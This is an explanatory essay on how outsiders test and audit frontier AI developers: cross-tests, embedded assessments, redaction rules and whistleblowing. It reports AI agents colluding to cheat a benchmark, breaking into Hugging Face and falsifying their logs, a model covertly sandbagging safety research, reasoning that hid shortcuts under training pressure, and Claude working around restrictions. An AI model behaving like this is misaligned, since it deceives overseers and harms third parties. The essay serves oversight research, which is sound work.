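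Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. But a company doesn't need a formal exchange to test models that are on sale. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations designed to provoke harmful behaviour in its own models and those of five other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek.

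### The agreement that fell through

OpenAI and Anthropic later considered making cross-tests a legal obligation, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026. According to a Chinese summary of the article, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a binding agreement earlier that year. Each would have tested the other's commercial models through an API for vulnerabilities and possible dangers, and each promised not to keep the other's data. The agreement did not cover unreleased models, so the tests could not have found a fault before the public started using a model.

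*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes coverage saying that the companies reached the contract stage of a deal to test each other's AI, then abandoned it "for unknown reasons". Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests some possible reasons, including distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. A tester could use the many outputs it collects this way. But this explanation is weak, because any customer could already buy outputs from the models that the agreement covered.

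Legal liability is a more plausible reason. A developer that releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing can't plead ignorance in court. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops models, said that the liability "would be enormous". A developer that stays out of cross-testing avoids creating a record of such warnings, even if its models are just as dangerous. Ehsan concludes that voluntary agreements are unstable and that a rule binding every developer would remove the advantage of staying out.

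### The argument over perplexity

In November 2026 the two companies began a public argument over how to limit AI progress. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the perplexity of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and suggested using such figures, which developers usually keep secret, as a common yardstick. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and before improving the model further with reinforcement learning.

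If a model gives the N tokens that actually come next in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Developers often use its logarithm, called the loss, which rises and falls with it.

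Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A developer would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called more generally for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

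Pachocki admitted that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Publishing the figures also put pressure on other developers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, and on Anthropic to explain why if it thought the measure was poor. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, did both in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) on 4 December, 12 days after Pachocki's post. Kaplan said he was "responding in kind", so in this case one company's disclosure encouraged another's.

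*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Kaplan used OpenAI's own figures to argue against its proposal. Kaplan compared them with each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
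| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, which had greatly improved OpenAI's models while their loss barely changed. Kaplan also had evidence, which only Anthropic could supply, that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. He feared that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards smaller pretrained models and more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe.

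Outsiders who don't sell models reached similar conclusions. Mowshowitz had already noticed in OpenAI's graph that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested the objection on open-weight models, whose perplexity anyone can measure. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models follow the same trend, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. This supports Kaplan's objection, but it also suggests such a limit could have a large effect.

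Kaplan could dispute what OpenAI's figures implied, but not whether they were correct. Each company measured loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Another model might split the four-token text above into two longer tokens and give the whole text the same probability, 1/256. Its perplexity would be 16 instead of 4, even though it predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz mentioned a concern that OpenAI had not corrected for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the way OpenAI measured perplexity had produced the shape of its curve. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI had admitted using only a small amount of unseen text. To settle the question, a rival would have to run OpenAI's pretrained models on a text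 that both companies accepted.

Anthropic's reply also gave competitors new information about its own progress. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) identified three unreleased models on the charts, from August, September and November 2026, the last much more capable than Fable 5.2. On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, fewer than people tended to assume. Rivals can use such figures to judge how far behind they are, but can't check the figures against Anthropic's records.

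### Competition and collusion

Developers that agree to limit their progress may also break competition law. On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow exemption from antitrust law. Altman then said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

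The suit is about an alleged agreement on pace. A company that independently tests a competitor's product and publishes accurate results is competing in the ordinary way, so antitrust law gives it little reason to withhold a fault it finds. The law is more of an obstacle when companies act together, for example by jointly delaying a dangerous type of model. An exemption would make joint action easier, but a broad one could also protect companies that agreed to hide one another's faults. Amodei suggested that government mediation would help. An official's presence would also make a secret agreement harder to reach.

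Confidentiality rules can keep companies silent even without such a bargain. If each company needs the other's permission to publish, both can withhold embarrassing results and expect the same in return. The abandoned agreement's promise not to keep the other side's data might also have left a tester without evidence for a public warning, if "data" included the model's answers. Ehsan worries that two dominant developers certifying each other's models could keep smaller competitors out without making anyone much safer. The two developers could reduce that risk by setting the tests in advance, promising to publish every result and letting other developers take part.

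A shared limit would also give each developer a strong reason to catch the others cheating, but not the means to do it. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. OpenAI can't confirm either delay by testing the models that Anthropic sells. To solve this, Kaplan proposes that independent auditors work inside the companies and verify measurements of models that outsiders can't access.

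## What do independent evaluators learn inside a company, and who decides what they publish?

Kaplan's proposal would extend embedded assessments, which Anthropic and OpenAI both began to try in 2026. In these assessments, independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the on-site inspections common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. It recommends that evaluators see as much as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers do, a standard usually called "employee-like access".

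### What tests of a finished model miss

Until 2026, most outside evaluators tested advanced models through an API, often using the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, developers use their strongest models internally long before they sell them, so a model could do serious damage inside the company, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor, before any outsider had tested it. Second, the risk depends on the company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. Third, the model may recognise the test and behave differently.

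Internal monitoring illustrates why evaluators need to examine a company's procedures as well as its software. Developers use software to monitor their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) and alert staff when an agent does something harmful. Suppose the software covers 60% of the agents' activity and flags 90% of the harmful actions in that activity, and staff properly review half of the alerts. Staff would then notice only 27% of all harmful actions (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5). An outsider who tested only the software would measure the 90% but not the other two figures, which come from the company's logs and staff.

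METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and, according to Charnock and colleagues, found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. This suggests that a skilled newcomer could find faults in a few weeks that the company's own staff had missed. It doesn't show how many faults remain, because METR examined only part of the system and nobody made a second search to compare with the first.

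Working on site also lets evaluators see material that a developer would never send off site, and ask for more data or talk to the staff responsible when they find something unexpected. If a serious incident occurs, evaluators who already know the company's systems can start work sooner. When OpenAI had such an incident in the summer of 2026, it had to make arrangements for evaluators from scratch.

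### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many made contact, worked together on ways to cheat the benchmark, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions:

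1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resembled ones METR had proposed in an earlier post about investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh and limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, as well as a break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned remedies. They could therefore describe the attack in detail, but not say whether it belonged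 to a wider pattern or whether OpenAI was responding well.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, records of what individual agents had done and thought. In their first report, they asked OpenAI how it had chosen them. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and explained that it had searched for signs of the break-in. Transcripts chosen this way can show how attackers behaved, but they are a poor guide to how many agents attacked, because agents that stayed out of the attack were less likely to be included. After the investigators pointed out in a second report what was missing, OpenAI arranged a third visit on 15 and 16 August. It supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them also in the first set, which it had found by searching for any agent that had used the main message board.

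The investigators then checked whether the larger set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the activity.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark graded them, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. At least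 a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries.

OpenAI drew on this work for its own report on the incident, which METR did not see before publication and did not try to confirm. The investigators gave the public a second account of the attack, with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, estimates of how complete the evidence was and a long list of things they could not rule out. Neither account fully corroborates the other, because OpenAI supplied the data for both. But the investigators' questions improved the evidence. If the team had left after the planned two days, it would have had less than a quarter of the transcripts it eventually reviewed.

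### What the investigators could not check

The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most direct way of testing causes, rerunning the scenario with one detail changed. For instance, giving the same agents only solvable tasks would have shown how much the impossible ones contributed. Instead, the investigators had to infer causes from the transcripts. They also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset, though OpenAI agreed to several requests.

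The investigators also had more evidence than they could read. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if each had only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators checked by hand where they could.

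METR describes several mistakes by these AI analysts. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying.

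GPT-5.6 Sol was also a poor choice to analyze the transcripts, since copies of it had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they said they might not have noticed if it had. Using another developer's model would have avoided this particular conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor's model. The investigators thought the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. They also thought they understood this incident less well than simpler ones they could study by hand.

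Charnock and colleagues criticise the limited access and the small number of staff. The investigators themselves, however, praised OpenAI for bringing them in during its own inquiry, sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and making nine researchers available to answer questions. They called the exercise an excellent precedent.

A footnote to their report gives a reason to treat this praise with some caution. METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that these concerns had affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their main conclusions. Few evaluators would admit this, and doing so makes the report more trustworthy in one way. It also shows that a company can influence what evaluators write even if it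 removes nothing from the report.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. It limited the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had contained more than 100, and it withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR states on the first page that OpenAI made no other redactions important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't confirm that statement, but METR would damage its reputation if someone later showed it to be false.

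### Anthropic's pledge and the speed of its research

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having evaluators work inside the company on an ongoing basis. Altman then promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea in general terms, but Charnock and colleagues don't record a similar commitment from either.

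Anthropic took its first large step on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give METR employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues. METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic has given up any right to block them.

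The best public example of what METR can learn at Anthropic comes mostly from before that announcement. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. If each model helps build a better one, a company's abilities could grow faster than its precautions. Outsiders can measure how quickly released models improve, but they need the company's internal records to find out why.

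The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

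METR's main estimate was that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. The difference might be because Anthropic's scores for its older models were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it.

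Readers can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but someone who doubts the 80% figure can't repeat the analysis and has to rely on METR's judgement. METR has less reason than Anthropic to slant the answer, so this is better than having only the company's word, but it leaves readers much worse off than the people who tested Sakana's published kernels and could see the fault for themselves.

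The access also led to a disagreement between METR and Anthropic. In August Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models with some passages removed, and METR read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Readers of the public version had no comparable evidence for judging when Anthropic should have given that warning.

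### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI took longer than Anthropic to act on its promise. It announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and Transluce, which both study how AI models misbehave, have published the fullest terms. The details below come from their announcements, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce), and from the statements collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

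| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Staff | Six people | Members of its team, whom OpenAI must approve |
| Main question | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would OpenAI notice? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? |
| Material | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
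| Redaction | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limit on publication | Nothing learned from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including problems that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can choose what to look for, run its own experiments on checkpoints from that run, and read the monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover the monitoring.

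The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies models' internal activity. It will examine training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it plans to publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but the other three pilots will probably provide a better independent check on OpenAI's claims.

All four subjects are useful, and OpenAI chose evaluators with relevant expertise. But each team sees only what OpenAI has agreed to show it for one purpose. An employee who noticed something odd in a training run could look through related files, ask people working nearby and read what colleagues had written about it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four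 organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None had access to Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

OpenAI also approves in advance a list of employees who can talk to Apollo. If anyone else contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could deter the employees with the most to report, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three researchers, which *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) discusses. Von Arx said that staff help outsiders find their blind spots. For example, evaluators can't ask for a test's results if they don't know the test exists.

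OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

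The evaluators are seeing material that few outsiders have seen, but their access falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a weaker pledge by several companies to work with external auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its terms.

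### Apollo's complaint

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about the scope of Apollo's pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes reported the complaint on 4 December in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), adding that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

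The disagreement is important because of the way Apollo works. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposes that a developer should make specific safety claims and that evaluators should try to verify or disprove each one. OpenAI's announcement listed four claims for Apollo to assess:

- Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not provoke models into attempting it.
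- Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
- If a model did reason about it, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Data from one part of one model's training could help with the first claim and perhaps the fourth. It could not settle the third, because a model that behaved well in training might behave differently when OpenAI's engineers gave it real work. Researchers at Nightingale also said that the limited access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

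OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into two stages and said the first would give access to "selected" models, checkpoints and other material. OpenAI may therefore think a narrow first stage fits the agreement, while Apollo expected a wider selection. But the announcement also said the first stage would include both public and unreleased models, in the plural, which is hard to reconcile with the scope Meinke describes. Outsiders would need to see the full agreement and Apollo's access requests to decide who is right.

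Apollo could complain openly because it had insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which allow it to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. Without them, Apollo might have finished the four months and published a report on one part of one model's training, and many readers would have mistaken the report for an assessment of OpenAI as a whole.

### Who decides what the public reads

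Developers have a reasonable case for controlling some of what evaluators publish. Anthropic argues that details of its safety work could help malicious people, and that figures on computing power or training are commercially sensitive. Evaluators on site may also come across secrets unrelated to their assessment. Anthropic said it redacted details from METR's study of AI progress because they "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason deserves more weight than a general appeal to trade secrets, since a precise account of how AI speeds up research might help rivals speed up their own and so add to the risk METR was measuring.

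But a company could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and readers would see the same gap in the text. So the rules on who may redact what, and whether the evaluator may comment on the redactions, matter as much as the evaluator's access. These rules varied considerably in 2026.

In the Hugging Face investigation and in METR's study of AI progress at Anthropic, the developer could redact any non-public information, which covers almost everything an embedded evaluator sees. Under its October 2026 terms, Anthropic can require redactions only in categories set in advance. Сизов gives customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model architecture as examples. METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it considers them justified. The study of AI progress appeared three weeks after Anthropic announced these terms, but it had started under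 the earlier arrangements, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic will remove under the new ones.

An evaluator's right to say that something is missing can be valuable even when it can't say what. In Dye's account, a company can withhold bad news because outsiders don't know whether it has any news to report. When an evaluator announces a redaction, readers know that the information exists. They should not automatically assume the worst, since developers have legitimate secrets. If the evaluator also says that the redaction was unjustified, readers have much better grounds for suspicion.

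OpenAI's rule on staff conversations is harder to defend. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was down for a month. Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent evidence or OpenAI formally confirms it. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, and a fact the company has confirmed is stronger evidence than an informal remark. But it also gives OpenAI a say over whether staff accounts of its own failings are published. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the outage, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

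Transluce faces an even broader restriction. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, a kind that conventional outside testing misses, but it can't publish any results about such models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model, and METR could tell the public about them because its agreement allowed it. If Transluce had found similar behaviour in an internal model under its present terms, it could have told OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but the public would have had to wait for OpenAI to disclose it.

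The committee will at least receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, so a project's managers won't be the only people who know what an evaluator found. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. But the committee's members still belong to the organisation being assessed, and Transluce's published terms don't require them to tell anyone else.

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving developers only a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. Evaluators would keep editorial control, state whether any redaction affected their conclusions and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer would then publish its plans for acting on the recommendations. If the company failed to address a serious problem, the problem would go to its board or a similar body, and then to a government agency if that failed too. Anthropic's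 October terms come close to the recommendation on redaction. OpenAI's terms with Apollo meet part of it by forbidding redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

An evaluator that a developer pays has a reason to please the developer. METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious form of this conflict by refusing payment for their assessments, though both accept computing and other practical help. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credit during its six days at OpenAI. Evaluators can't spend this credit on salaries, so it gives them less reason to be lenient than a fee would, but it makes their work depend on the company's cooperation. OpenAI limited how much text the investigators' AI analysts could process each minute, then raised the limit tenfold over the three visits. The analysis would have been much slower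 under the original limit.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. That independence will be harder to achieve as the work grows. Anthropic has recruited the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture has far more staff than a small non-profit and could assess many parts of a company at once. It also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits commercially when they trust the technology. If Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations, it will be difficult to call Accenture financially independent for that work. Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system.

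Goodfire has a different potential conflict. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator that a developer might buy has reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even if the evaluator doesn't want to sell.

Developers also choose which evaluators to let in. OpenAI selected its four organisations and must approve each member of Transluce's team, which lets it screen for security risks and conflicts of interest. A company could use the same power to reject a harsh critic and give security as the reason. Even an evaluator that refuses payment has to consider how the company will react to its report if it wants to be invited back, as METR admitted after the Hugging Face investigation.

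A legal duty to hire an auditor would only partly solve the problem, because a developer could still look for a lenient one. Illinois has passed a law requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety rules. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, but those inspectors work for the regulator, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot replace them.

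## How do developers and regulators conceal wrongdoing, and how does it come out?

Evaluators inside a company depend on the company to show them the right material, and a company with something to hide has reason to withhold it. Suppose staff find that a model gives usable help with making a weapon in five out of 100 test conversations. The company could lie about the result, leave it out, delay reporting it or keep its staff quiet.

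- Lying: the company publishes a result of zero.
- Omission: it publishes the tests that the model passed and never mentions this one.
- Delay: it publishes the result six months after releasing the model.
- Silencing staff: it makes clear to the people who ran the test that they will lose their jobs or shares if they talk about it.

Somebody may later expose a lie by comparing it with the data, but when a company omits a test result, outsiders have nothing to compare unless they know the test took place. A late report can look candid because readers seldom know how long the company had the result. Silencing staff makes lies, omissions and delays safer for the company, since employees are often the only people outside management who know what happened.

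Lying carries more legal risk than silence, because a company that says nothing about a bad result often breaks no law. Since January 2026, California has banned developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### Failings that developers reported themselves

Developers don't hide everything. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published unflattering evidence that outsiders would have struggled to obtain.

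OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. After staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, they gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items on the safety tasks and about 16% on the others. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour, and the company did not find its exact cause.

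Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that it had accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to a model's written reasoning during training. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like progress to anyone reading only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

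A company has little reason to invent faults in its own products, so these admissions are more believable than a safety score published at launch. They also show that some developers look for problems and will publish what they find. But readers can't tell what else the companies found. The three reports were about model behavior and an engineering mistake, and a manager who ignored a warning or misled a customer would have much stronger reasons to keep quiet.

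In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A company can be this late because it fails to notice a problem, which is a fault in its monitoring, or because it notices and waits, which is closer to concealment. To tell which, an outsider would need dated logs or messages showing when staff first saw the tip.

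### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that the agreements also barred former staff from mentioning that the agreements existed.

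OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, and Kokotajlo's gamble succeeded. Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity. Vox then obtained company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers. His signature doesn't prove he had read the clause, but without the documents outsiders would have had only his word.

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter. They said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

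Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for offering few details. The complaint was fair, but it also shows how well confidentiality agreements work, because readers could not tell whether the signatories had evidence they were not free to share or had little evidence at all.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

Two years later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, on 1 October 2026, the company said they had mishandled information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). A week later the three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

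Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way.

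Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning. According to the letter, board members and executives supported this work, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. By her account, she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information to The Information, which had reported that OpenAI's newest models might be harder to monitor.

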